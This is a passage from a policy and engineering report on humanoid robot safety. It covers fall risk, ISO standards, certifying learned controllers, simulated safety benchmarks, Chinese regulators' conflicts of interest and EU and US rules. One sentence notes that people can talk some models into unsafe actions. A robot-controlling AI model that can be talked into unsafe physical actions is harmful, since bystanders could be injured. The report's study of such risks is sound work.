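The distance formula makes this worse because it is designed to stop the robot just before the person reaches it. At 0.5 metres per second, a person who starts 1.21 metres away may be only 0.33 metres from the robot when it stops, well within reach of a falling 1.3-metre robot. Keeping the person clear of a fall in any direction would take about a metre more, or 2.2 metres in all, which is too far for the robot to be much use as a helper.

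A slightly gentler kind of emergency stop, called a category 1 stop, helps. On Digit, a humanoid from the American firm Agility Robotics, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. But this means the balance software has to work during the emergency, even though a fault in that software may have caused it.

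*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". A fail-passive machine becomes safe when it stops working, but a humanoid doesn't. The paper examines a humanoid at a workstation with a light curtain on the open side. Established methods can assess the curtain and the industrial computer that reads it, but not yet what happens next inside the robot, whose stopping time depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride. The paper therefore doesn't claim a certified safety level for the whole robot.

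For the curtain, it uses a formula from another standard, ISO 13855:

$$S=K\,T+C.$$

The curtain has to stand at least $KT + C$ from the danger, where $K$ is 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person, $T$ is the total stopping time, and $C$ depends on how small an object the curtain can detect. If it detects objects 30 millimetres wide, $C$ is 128 millimetres. A robot that stops in one second therefore needs a distance of 1.73 metres. If an awkward point in its stride extends the stopping time to 1.5 seconds, the distance becomes 2.53 metres. A factory would have to use the longest stopping time it had measured, without knowing whether a longer one was possible. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, so the study limits its route and speed as well. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 splits $C$ into two terms and sets a floor of 100 millimetres, according to the trade publication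 Drives and Controls, but the stopping time matters just as much in the new version.

Falls could become common because there are so many robots. Beijing's target is for robots to run more than 2,000 hours between failures. Ten thousand robots that each worked 2,000 hours a year and just met the target would fail 10,000 times a year in total. If one failure in twenty made the robot fall over, that would be 500 falls. Most would hurt nobody, but some of those in busy shops or nursing homes would probably injure people.

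### What the ISO standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has three standards, one of them still an early draft, that together cover most of the places a humanoid might work.

| Standard | Machines and places covered | Main gap for humanoids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, and their installation in workplaces closed to the public | Risks of a robot that moves around and balances | Published in February 2025 |
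| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical use | 2014 edition current; revision in final approval as of June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance | Homes, shops, shows, and robots that an operator drives | Committee draft as of June 2026 |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers emergency stops, guards, minimum distances, force limits and, new in this edition, cybersecurity. It was written for settings where everyone near the robot is a working adult, and its numerical limits were not meant for a child at an amusement park.

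The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because safety around people depends on the whole application: the robot, its tool, the object it holds, the task and the surroundings. The same robot may be safe handing someone a box of tissues but dangerous handing them a hot metal bolt. A factory can validate the application once for a fixed arm that does the same job for five years. But a humanoid's selling point is that its owner can give it new jobs at short notice, and strictly speaking each one would need its own assessment.

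The revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will matter most for robots in homes and shops. It sets conditions for physical contact between people and robots and gives more detail on the reliability of safety functions. By June 2026 it had been registered for formal approval, the last stage before publication.

No existing standard fully covered balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, ISO 10218 didn't deal with the risks of mobility, ISO 13482 didn't cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless trucks excluded balancing machines. Such robots were already in use when ISO received the proposal.

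The resulting draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines with any number of legs, wheels or arms. By June 2026, a committee was reviewing it. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft before final approval, and a second part on installation will follow separately. For now, a maker that wants to certify a humanoid for factory work has no finished international standard written for machines that can fall over. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, although a teleoperated humanoid can fall on someone just as easily as an autonomous one, and many robots in China still rely on operators.

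China's own factory standard, GB 11291, dates from before the international standard took in the rules on sharing space with people.

### Why a neural network is hard to prove safe

Even if engineers could keep the robot from falling, they would still have to show that it reliably detects people and keeps its arms away from them.

Safety engineers grade a safety function by how often it fails dangerously. The strictest grade in common use for machines, performance level e, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Nobody tests a device for that long, so for hardware, engineers combine the known failure rates of the parts and add backups. For software, they specify exactly what the program must do, review the code and test each branch.

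That doesn't work for a vision-language-action model, which has no line of code telling the robot to stop when a child is in the way. Its behaviour around children comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers can't yet read most of them as rules. They also can't test every case. Even a small camera image of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 900,000 colour values, and a slight change in light or clothing may turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

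The remaining option is to run the robot and count its failures. Under the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating performance level e with 95 percent confidence would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. Digit's fleet had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, we could conclude only that the rate was below about one dangerous failure per 22,000 hours. Ten thousand robots could collect 30 million hours in a year and a half, but the count would have to restart after any update that changed the model's behaviour.

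Bricher and Müller connected a depth camera to a robot arm and compared four kinds of neural network for locating a person or the parts of a person's body. The arm slowed down according to which part was closest. In a screw-driving task, this saved up to 15 percent of the time compared with ordinary safety equipment. To measure the system's delay, they flashed a light bulb and timed how long the arm took to slow down, repeating this for 300 seconds with each method.

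The longest delay in a year may exceed the longest in five minutes, and safety standards require the worst case. Depth cameras sometimes report false distances close to zero, so the system ignored very small readings. This avoids needless slowing, but it could make the robot miss a hand right in front of the camera. Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study rather than a certifiable safety device.

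### Tests of the planners themselves

Researchers have also begun to test whether the models that choose a robot's actions understand physical danger. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a vision-language-action model in simulated homes to finish its tasks while keeping the total cost of unsafe events under a limit. In mathematical terms, they looked for a policy $\pi$ that solves

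$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b,$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward for completing tasks, $J_C$ is the average cost of safety violations, and $b$ is the limit. The trained model had 83.58 percent less of this cost than the best earlier method, and it completed slightly more tasks. This is good evidence against the view that safety always makes a robot less useful. But about a sixth of the cost remained, and a limit on the average still allows an occasional bad accident.

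*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model controlling a simulated robot takes each precaution at the right moment, using 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks. Checking only the end result would miss some dangers, because a robot that turned off a stove an hour late would still leave the kitchen looking safe. Lu and colleagues tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, and found that they often failed to notice risks that arose during a task. Telling the models to reason about safety first made them safer, but they often completed fewer tasks.

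*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how well models judge what a robot should do, using images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. The best combination of model and written rules gave the desired answer 84.3 percent of the time.

The models in all three studies are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. A higher score still wouldn't be enough for certification, because such benchmarks are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A perfect result on 161 independent scenarios would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 2 percent, and none of the three studies put a real person next to a humanoid. People can also talk some models into unsafe actions, so a test with only well-behaved users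 will underestimate the risk.

### A second controller that can overrule the first

The most promising remedy is to add a separate, simpler controller that monitors the robot and overrides the learned planner when the robot comes too close to a limit. Safety then doesn't depend on the planner, and engineers can certify the simpler controller by the usual methods.

In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics describes how hard it was to make its Digit robot stop safely. By its third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility added an external safety controller, but Digit fell over when communication failed. The company then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a controlled stop that works even when communication is lost. It still kept every deployed Digit behind barriers.

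The new Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without them. It uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, stops or sits down to avoid a collision, and gives light and sound signals before it moves. This would be an advance if it holds up in use, but the simple safety controller depends on a more complicated system for detecting people. If that system misses someone, the controller gets no signal to intervene. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids near people are still less predictable and riskier than similar machines on wheels.

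A mathematical version of the same idea is a "control barrier function". The engineer defines a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe, such as the predicted closest distance to a person minus the distance required. A filter then changes the planner's command $u_{\text{plan}}$ as little as possible:

$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{plan}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

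where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may use up what is left.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) judges safety by the closest distance between robot and person during the whole braking manoeuvre, because the present distance can look safer than it is. In its example, a robot is moving at 1 metre per second with a person 2 metres away, and by the time it stops they are only 0.43 metres apart. The filter predicts this and slows the robot earlier.

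The guarantee holds if its assumptions about how fast the person moves, how hard the robot can brake and how accurately it sees are correct. An engineer can measure the braking of a wheeled arm, but a humanoid that brakes too sharply may tip forward, so the filter would also need a reliable model of the robot's balance.

### Falling well

A humanoid that cannot avoid falling could try to fall safely by bending its knees to lower its centre of mass, turning away from people and landing on padded parts. Crouching until the centre of mass was at 0.35 metres would reduce the energy of a 35-kilogram robot's fall from about 220 joules to 120.

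That is still far above the limit for contact with a person's chest, so the direction of the fall matters more than how soft the landing is. A fall away from a person is safe at either height, but in a crowd there may be no empty space to fall into. To control its fall, the robot also needs power, working joints and about a second to act, and it may have none of these if the battery or the main computer has failed.

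Designers can avoid much of the problem by using a wide, heavy base with wheels. China's deployment programme counts wheeled humanoids towards its goals, and many factories have flat floors. Shops and hospitals seem to have little reason to accept the danger of legs unless the robot has to climb stairs or step over things.

Research on these questions is growing. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, most of them on physical safety, including ways to handle falls and hardware faults. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards, and the review found that standards lagged behind the technology.

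### Starting where few people are

Until the engineering improves, restricting where robots work is the safety measure that depends least on the robot itself. Agility wants to start in factories, then move to staff-only areas in hospitals and shops, and only later work around customers and in homes. Each step would provide evidence for the next.

Agility has a commercial interest in this argument. It lost far more than it earned in 2025, and it hopes a reputation for safety will win it customers. The order still makes sense, because trained adults in a closed building are easier to protect than children at a show. China's market has partly developed in the opposite order, with rented robots performing for the public while factory models are still in trials.

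Barriers take up a lot of floor space, though. Daniel Diez, a senior executive at Agility, said that a warehouse couldn't put a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres. Factories will therefore want to remove the barriers as soon as they can, and someone has to decide when there is enough evidence that the robots are safe without them.

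A regulator could make that decision in stages. Suppose it allowed robots into staff-only areas once testing had shown, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause fewer than one serious injury in 100,000 hours. That would take 300,000 hours without a serious injury, or 100 robots working 3,000 hours each. For work among the public, the regulator could require ten times as many hours. Test conditions would have to resemble those of the next stage, because testing a robot behind a wall gives almost no evidence of how it behaves beside a person.

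The regulator would also need a rule for software updates. Agility, which is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions, argues for measuring how models fail and monitoring them after deployment. Monitoring could catch a model that was getting worse, but only after the decline had begun. A cautious rule would send a robot back a stage after a major update, but this would give its maker a reason to update less often, even when an update would fix a fault.

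### The tests China is writing

China is preparing common test methods for humanoids. More than 200 representatives met in Wuhan on 13 August 2026 to start drafting seven national standards, according to *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* (朱雨蒙, 2026), a short item for the financial news service 人民财讯. The topics of the standards include general rules, perception, planning and motion control. Unitree, Xiaomi, Galbot and several universities, including one from Germany, took part.

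The named subjects match those of the six national standards for humanoids. For the 90 percent success rate in grasping rigid objects, for example, a test method would specify the objects, the lighting, the number of attempts and what counts as a grasp. Without it, two laboratories could test the same robot and get different results.

The shared simulator that comes with the six standards will help with this. It is also the only practical way to test thousands of near-collisions with children. But simulators are least accurate at modelling contact between feet, floor and bodies, which is when falls are most dangerous, so laboratories would have to check the results with real robots and dummies.

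China may have to invent some of these tests. The planning standard adopts no international standard because none exists on the subject, according to its official description, as reported in 卓然's interview in Beijing Daily. Xinhua reports that MIIT's August draft on humanoid standards also calls for testing and evaluation methods and that, by the draft's count, more than 100 humanoid standards are in development or early research in China and abroad.

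The most useful safety tests would be ones that a robot maker might prefer to avoid. A laboratory could press the emergency stop at many points in the robot's stride and record the longest stopping time and every fall. It could cover a camera, cut the communication link or push the robot while it carries a load. It could also send child-sized dummies towards the robot from the side, and repeat all these tests after a software update. The motion-control and perception standards could include such tests, but their published subjects don't show whether they will.

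## Whether the ministry that promotes robots can police them

MIIT sets deployment goals for humanoid robots, is preparing their mandatory safety standards, and relies on the same companies for both. Strict safety rules can make robots harder to sell, so the ministry has a reason to soften them, and the makers it consults have a stronger reason. MIIT has held the same two roles for electric and driver-assisted cars. It has acted against carmakers, sometimes within weeks, but mostly with powers it doesn't have over robots.

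### One department with both jobs

Even within MIIT, promoting robots and policing them are not clearly separate roles. In its notice, MIIT asks anyone who objects to the nine proposed mandatory standards to e-mail its science department. The head of that department, Wei Wei, also publicly argues for humanoids.

The ministry's dual role as promoter and regulator can affect a standard even if nobody is corrupt. Drafters make hundreds of small choices, such as how many times a laboratory must press the emergency stop, and few outsiders will notice if most of those choices favor manufacturers. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1975 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

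In its early plans for a humanoid robot standards committee, MIIT put capability ahead of safety. The founding plan, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案* (2024), includes safety standards in the committee's remit, but its list of urgent standards covers perception, decision-making, object handling, interfaces between parts, and simulation. Safety and ethics appear in the next item, as subjects for preliminary research.

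The committee was still working on the basics in the summer of 2026. 殷成欣, who heads planning in its secretariat, told 杨 (2026), a reporter for the electronics industry newspaper 中国电子报, that in mid-July the committee had presented its research so far on a safety framework. The framework is ambitious, covering a robot from development and training to retirement, but MIIT had published its deployment quotas five weeks before that presentation.

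### Seventy-six members

The committee's final membership list is public and includes each member's employer. The table below sorts the members in SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) by type of employer.

| Employer | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 35 | 46% |
| Regional humanoid innovation centres, set up as companies | 5 | 7% |
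| MIIT, its institutes and the Chinese Institute of Electronics | 12 | 16% |
| Universities | 14 | 18% |
| Other research bodies | 10 | 13% |

Companies and innovation centres together hold 40 of the committee's 76 seats. All the member companies are Chinese-owned, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, chairs the committee. His five deputies are Unitree's founder, AgiBot's co-founder, the leaders of the Beijing and Shanghai innovation centres, and someone from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, which runs the secretariat. The Beijing centre led the drafting of the national standard on motion control, and it also builds robots. 卓然 reports that one of them won the 100 metres at this year's humanoid games.

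Companies could probably block a standard if they voted together. In China's national technical committees, a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If MIIT's committee follows the same rule and everyone votes, 20 members could block a draft. But the companies don't all have the same interests. China Southern Power Grid, for instance, would have robots working among its own staff, so it has good reason to want them safe.

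The list includes no hospital, insurer, consumer group or trade union, and nobody from SAMR or the Cyberspace Administration. The closest to an outside safety authority is a member from a natural disaster research institute under the emergency management ministry. A nursing home that wanted a stricter limit on how fast a robot may lift a patient would have to submit a public comment.

The two founders on the committee openly regard standards as a way to sell more robots. China Daily (2026) reported in March that AgiBot's Peng Zhihui called standardization "an accelerator for industrial implementation". *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* (Ma, 2026) reports that officials at the committee's July meeting likewise described standards as a foundation for large-scale commercialization. The safety rules won't necessarily be weak, since makers also lose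 sales if buyers are afraid of their robots. But makers who see standards this way have little reason to support a rule that costs them more than they gain in sales from reassuring buyers.

Cheung (2025), in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, fears the opposite, that the state will control the companies. Working from an earlier list of 65 names, he describes the committee as a tool of strategic coordination, because standards help determine which firms can sell to state buyers. He points to members from defence-linked universities and from an institute that promotes Chinese encryption. His evidence is good on who was invited but can't show what standards they will write. The two worries are also compatible, since MIIT could choose members to suit its strategy and still depend on them for the technical numbers.

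Other standards bodies offer only a limited check. A separate national committee for robotics managed the perception standard that SAMR approved in October, but Gasgoo lists Unitree, UBTech and Xiaomi among that standard's drafters also. SESEC expects MIIT's new committee to compete with the national subcommittee on AI, but that subcommittee's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT. An engineer from the institute is also a deputy secretary-general of the humanoid committee.

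### Three makers and the ethics standard

UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the proposed ethics standard, according to Stan. All three stand to gain or lose a lot from it, particularly UBTech because of its emotional companion robot.

There is no public record of what each firm contributed. The proposed limits on excessive companionship are some evidence that the makers don't control the process, since UBTech is unlikely to have chosen them for itself.

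It is weak evidence, though, because the proposal still consists mostly of aims. The makers' influence will matter more when someone has to define "excessive". If the final text only required a reminder after three hours of conversation, UBTech could sell almost the same robot. A better test will be which provisions are narrower in the draft that MIIT eventually publishes than in the December proposal.

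### The argument for letting makers help

Makers know things that officials can't easily learn elsewhere, such as how often a joint overheats or how a robot falls when a motor fails. Without their help, the ministry might set a force limit that no useful robot could meet, or a test that a dangerous robot could pass. 鄂磊, the standards chief at the Beijing centre, told 卓然 that older industries usually mass-produced first and wrote standards later. This time, the authorities wanted leading companies and research institutes to give guidance earlier. He says the numbers in the first six standards came from repeated discussions with large firms, start-ups and organisations that use robots.

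Company engineers also write much of the text of safety standards in other countries and at ISO, but the other participants vary. The European Union pays for consumer groups and trade unions to take part in its standards work because they can rarely afford to send experts themselves. China could do the same without removing any robot makers from the committee.

China's procedure for mandatory standards includes some protections, such as public comment and a review panel that excludes the drafters. These should catch an obviously bad rule but are less likely to catch a subtly weak test, because many of the people who understand humanoids well enough to notice the weakness work for the makers or do research with them.

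### What each agency has done so far

The government can also point out that several agencies besides MIIT have their own powers over robots, but so far those agencies have mostly issued guidance and voluntary standards.

| Agency | Action on robots so far | Stronger power available |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Deployment quotas, voluntary standards, identity numbers, nine proposed mandatory standards | Penalties for makers that fail to report or fix security flaws |
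| SAMR | Approval of six voluntary national standards | Recalls of consumer robots and fines for unsafe products |
| Cyberspace Administration | Rules on human-like AI services, which may cover companion robots | Fines for misuse of personal data, suspension of online services |
| Science ministry | Ethics guidelines for research | Action against institutions that skip a required ethics review |
| Emergency management authorities | No robot-specific action made public | Orders to stop dangerous work at a factory |

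None of these agencies appears to have publicly recalled a humanoid, banned a model or fined a manufacturer over an injury. Serious accidents have been rare, and the agencies may have issued warnings without publishing them. But no agency is known to have made a humanoid manufacturer take an expensive safety measure.

The agencies are also less separate than the table suggests. MIIT drafted its *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* with the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies. The measures require organisations that develop AI to have an ethics committee, and the draft allowed a company to set up its own or pay an outside one. The government issued the final trial version in April 2026. A month later, the Cyberspace Administration joined MIIT and the NDRC in encouraging trials of robots for housework and care.

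SAMR is probably the best candidate for an independent check. It has no deployment quota, and it can seek a recall of a product it considers unreasonably dangerous, even if no standard covers the fault. Its record with cars suggests that this power can work well.

### What happened with cars

China began subsidising electric cars in 2009, and MIIT helped run the programme while also deciding which models could go on sale. The first mandatory safety standards written for electric cars took effect in January 2021, when the country already had almost 5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles. Voluntary battery standards existed before that, and MIIT could require compliance with them when it approved a model. One of the 2021 standards required a warning at least five minutes before a battery fire endangered the people inside. A stricter version, in force for new models since 1 July 2026,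 requires that the battery not catch fire or explode when one cell overheats.

MIIT sometimes acted before it had a mandatory standard. In January 2016 it suspended subsidies for electric buses that used a type of lithium battery it considered a fire risk. Its role in promoting electric vehicles gave it leverage, since few makers could sell buses without the subsidy. The decision also hurt South Korean battery makers and helped Chinese ones that used a different chemistry, so it's hard to tell how much of the motive was safety.

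Driver assistance is a closer parallel to robots because in both cases software controls the movement and a person is supposed to supervise. In 2020 eleven government bodies, including MIIT, set a goal of producing cars that could drive themselves under certain conditions on a large scale by 2025. Meanwhile, carmakers competed to advertise "smart driving" systems that still needed the driver's full attention.

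On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour on an expressway in Anhui province with driver assistance on. Road works had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi, the system gave a warning and began to brake, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, killing three university students.

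| Date | Step | Time from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | MIIT and SAMR publish a notice against exaggerated claims and unregistered software updates | One month before |
| 16 April 2025 | MIIT calls in car makers and tells them to follow the notice | 18 days |
| 17 September 2025 | MIIT publishes a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance | Under 6 months |
| 19 September 2025 | Xiaomi announces the recall of 116,887 SU7s through SAMR, to be fixed by a software update | Under 6 months |
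| 2027 | Planned start of the mandatory standard | At least 21 months |

The first row counts in MIIT's favour, because the ministry had seen the problem before the crash. But the notice had not yet changed the industry's advertising. After the April meeting, makers quickly replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in their ads. The planned standard goes further and requires the car to check whether the driver is paying attention.

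The 21-month figure depends on which crash you count from. In August 2021 an entrepreneur died in a NIO car that was using a similar system, and the binding rule will have taken more than five years from that crash. A G1 robot injured a child at a festival in March 2026, and the mandatory standards could plausibly take effect three to five years later, between April 2029 and April 2031. That delay would be similar to the one for cars, though the robot injuries have been much less serious, so MIIT is at least starting before any known death.

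The ministry can also move faster when a rule is simple. In May 2025 it proposed a mandatory standard for car door handles, after complaints that electric handles could trap people in a crash. It issued the final text in early 2026, and the rule takes effect for new models in January 2027. That is 20 months from the stage the humanoid standards have now reached to the rule taking effect. At that speed, a standard for robot chargers could be in force by August 2028.

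### Powers that MIIT has over cars but not robots

MIIT also both promotes and regulates self-driving cars, and it let a production target for them slip. By December 2025, when cars with conditional self-driving were supposed to be in large-scale production, it had approved only two models. It limited one to 50 kilometres an hour and the other to 80, and allowed both only on specified roads. Unsettled liability law and immature technology may explain part of the delay. Still, the ministry did not approve more models to meet the goal, though it could have.

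MIIT could hold these cars back because nobody can sell a car in China without its permission. A humanoid maker needs no such permission, so the ministry would have to either persuade the maker to wait or ask another agency to act. The ministry has some influence through the deployment programme, because it could exclude a dangerous model from state sites, but it has less over a company that rents robots out for shows.

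Cars also had number plates, compulsory insurance and police investigations of fatal crashes long before they had AI. New passenger cars have had to carry crash-data recorders since 2022, so Xiaomi could publish a second-by-second account within three days of the crash, though the public had to rely on the company for it. Nobody published a comparable record after the robot kicked a boy in Xinjiang.

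The proposed data-recording standard would help close this gap, but probably not before 2029. Until then, the quick meeting with makers is the part of the car precedent that transfers best, and it needs no new law. MIIT could immediately call in Unitree, AgiBot and the large rental firms and tell them to keep audiences out of a robot's reach.

In other ways, the car and humanoid industries are very similar. Both have price wars, exaggerated advertising and products whose behaviour can change overnight with an update. Xiaomi and XPeng make both cars and humanoids, and both sit on the standards committee. They have already learned what MIIT will tolerate, which may make them more careful than a start-up that has never dealt with a safety regulator.

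### Local governments

Local governments have a similar conflict of interest and deal with the robots more directly. A city may subsidise a robot maker, offer it a test site and own shares in it through an investment fund. It also employs the market inspectors who check products and the emergency management officials who check workplaces. Ministries in Beijing guide these officials, but the local government largely controls their budgets and careers.

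E-Town, a development zone in south-east Beijing, shows how close the roles of promoter and regulator can be. The Beijing Municipal Government credits companies from the zone with a significant part in the first national humanoid standards. The zone also hosts the robot identity platform, a project led by MIIT's committee, according to *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*. Having makers, test centres and records in one place is convenient, but it also means that an official there who reported a serious fault would be reporting on one of the zone's own successes.

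Deployment quotas add to the pressure. If a city inspector stopped ten unsafe robots in October, the province would have ten fewer to report in November. The inspector works in a different department from the officials who report the numbers, but they all answer to the same provincial or city leaders.

Those leaders also have a strong reason to prevent deaths, because a major workplace accident can end an official's career. That pressure is much weaker for a bruised arm or a near miss. The same pressure can also lead officials to conceal accidents, although the law punishes concealment.

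The conflict is smaller when a robot works far from where it was made. Officials in Xinjiang have little to lose if Unitree, which is based in Hangzhou, has a bad year. They can make a park put up a barrier, but they can't easily make Unitree change its design. Unitree would also report a possible defect in a consumer robot to the market regulator in Zhejiang, the province that benefits most from its success. SAMR handles car recalls centrally, and it could reduce the conflict by doing the same for humanoids.

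## How other governments check Chinese robots

A Chinese robot must meet local law wherever its maker sells it, so foreign governments don't have to rely on MIIT's judgement. In the European Union, much of that law concerns whether the robot could hurt someone, though the maker does most of the checking itself. The United States has no general federal approval process for a robot's physical safety, but since July 2026 it has blocked most new foreign models on security grounds.

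### A humanoid arrives in Rotterdam

Suppose a Hangzhou firm sells a new humanoid robot to a warehouse in Rotterdam in March 2027. The main law covering the sale is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The firm has to assess the robot's risks, reduce them, compile a technical file, sign a declaration that the robot complies, and attach the CE mark. The importer has to check that the firm has done this.

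The regulation sets broad goals. For example, a machine must be stable enough not to fall over in use, and a fault in its control system must not create a danger. European standards usually turn such goals into tests, and the law presumes that a machine complies if it passes them. But there is no finished standard for a machine that balances on two legs, so the Hangzhou firm would have to produce its own argument that the robot won't fall on a warehouse worker.

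The firm usually judges that case itself too, and the CE mark doesn't mean that anyone else has inspected the robot. Only some products need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The new regulation adds machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to that group if they perform a safety function.

| Part of the robot | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Frame, motors and brakes | The maker |
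| A conventional person-detecting scanner, sold as a separate part | The scanner's maker if it fully follows European standards, otherwise an outside body |
| A self-evolving network that detects people and stops the robot | An outside body |
| A learned planner with no safety function | The maker |

A vision-language-action model may therefore control where the arm goes without any outsider examining it, as long as the robot relies on a conventional scanner to stop the arm. The balance controller, which developers often train by machine learning, is harder to classify. Its failure could injure someone, so it arguably performs a safety function, but the maker is the first to decide whether it does, in its own risk assessment.

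It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. If it doesn't, a maker could freeze its model at the factory and avoid the outside assessor.

### What the AI Act still covers

The law firm Cooley explains that AI used as a safety component in a machine could have fallen under both the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and the Machinery Regulation. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. It is dated 8 July 2026 and was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

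The omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. In principle, a machinery maker no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. The Commission is supposed to fill the gap. It may add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to the EU Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. How much protection the change removes depends on which requirements the Commission adds.

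The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for other products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

Emotion recognition is one of those sensitive uses, and the AI Act regulates it more directly than a robot's physical movements. A companion robot such as UBTech's U1 would probably fall under the high-risk rules from December 2027 if it inferred its owner's feelings from their face or voice. The Act has prohibited the Rotterdam warehouse from using the same feature on staff since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

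### After the sale in Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, including robots. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to design products securely, fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Most makers can certify their own products, but some types, such as security cameras, need an outside assessor unless the maker follows European standards.

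Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn European authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. This rule might not have covered the wireless flaw that researchers found in Unitree's robots in 2025, because nobody reported attackers using it. From December 2027, leaving such a flaw unfixed could itself break the law.

If the Rotterdam robot injures someone, Dutch inspectors can demand the technical file, order changes or take the model off the market. Other EU countries can then act on the same finding. The employer has separate duties to its staff. An injured person can also sue the importer, which is much easier than suing a firm in Hangzhou. New EU liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make it easier to prove a defect in a complicated machine.

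Governments mostly use these powers after something has gone wrong or an inspector has become suspicious. If a robot has no learned safety function, an independent engineer might not examine its balance until investigating a fall.

### The same robot in Ohio

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not approve robots before sale and has no standard written specifically for them. Its rules apply to employers, who must guard dangerous machines, cut their power during maintenance and protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Employers must report a death within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24.

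The American robot safety standard, R15.06, is the national version of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but an OSHA inspector can cite it as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard. Electrical equipment in workplaces also generally needs approval from a recognised outside laboratory. That approval mainly concerns shocks and fires and doesn't show that the robot can stop without falling over.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a home robot, and the maker or importer must report a dangerous defect within 24 hours. Companies may worry more about lawsuits than about either agency, though again the importer is easier to sue than the maker.

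The American system therefore does even less than the European one to check a humanoid's physical safety before sale. But a rule about radio equipment would probably keep the Hangzhou firm's robot from ever reaching Ohio.

### The ban on new foreign models

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC must refuse to authorise anything on its Covered List of security risks. On 28 July 2026 it added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026). The law firm Fenwick says the term covers mobile machines, including humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots, so an arm bolted to a factory floor should fall outside it.

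The ban applies to every foreign country, so it would also block a new German humanoid. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes it as neutral on paper but widely understood to be aimed at China.

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the ban doesn't stop owners from using their robots, doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, and still lets companies import and sell models that the agency had already authorised. An American shop can therefore keep selling an old Chinese humanoid but not a newer, safer version of it. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese companies were still working out how the ban would affect their future products.

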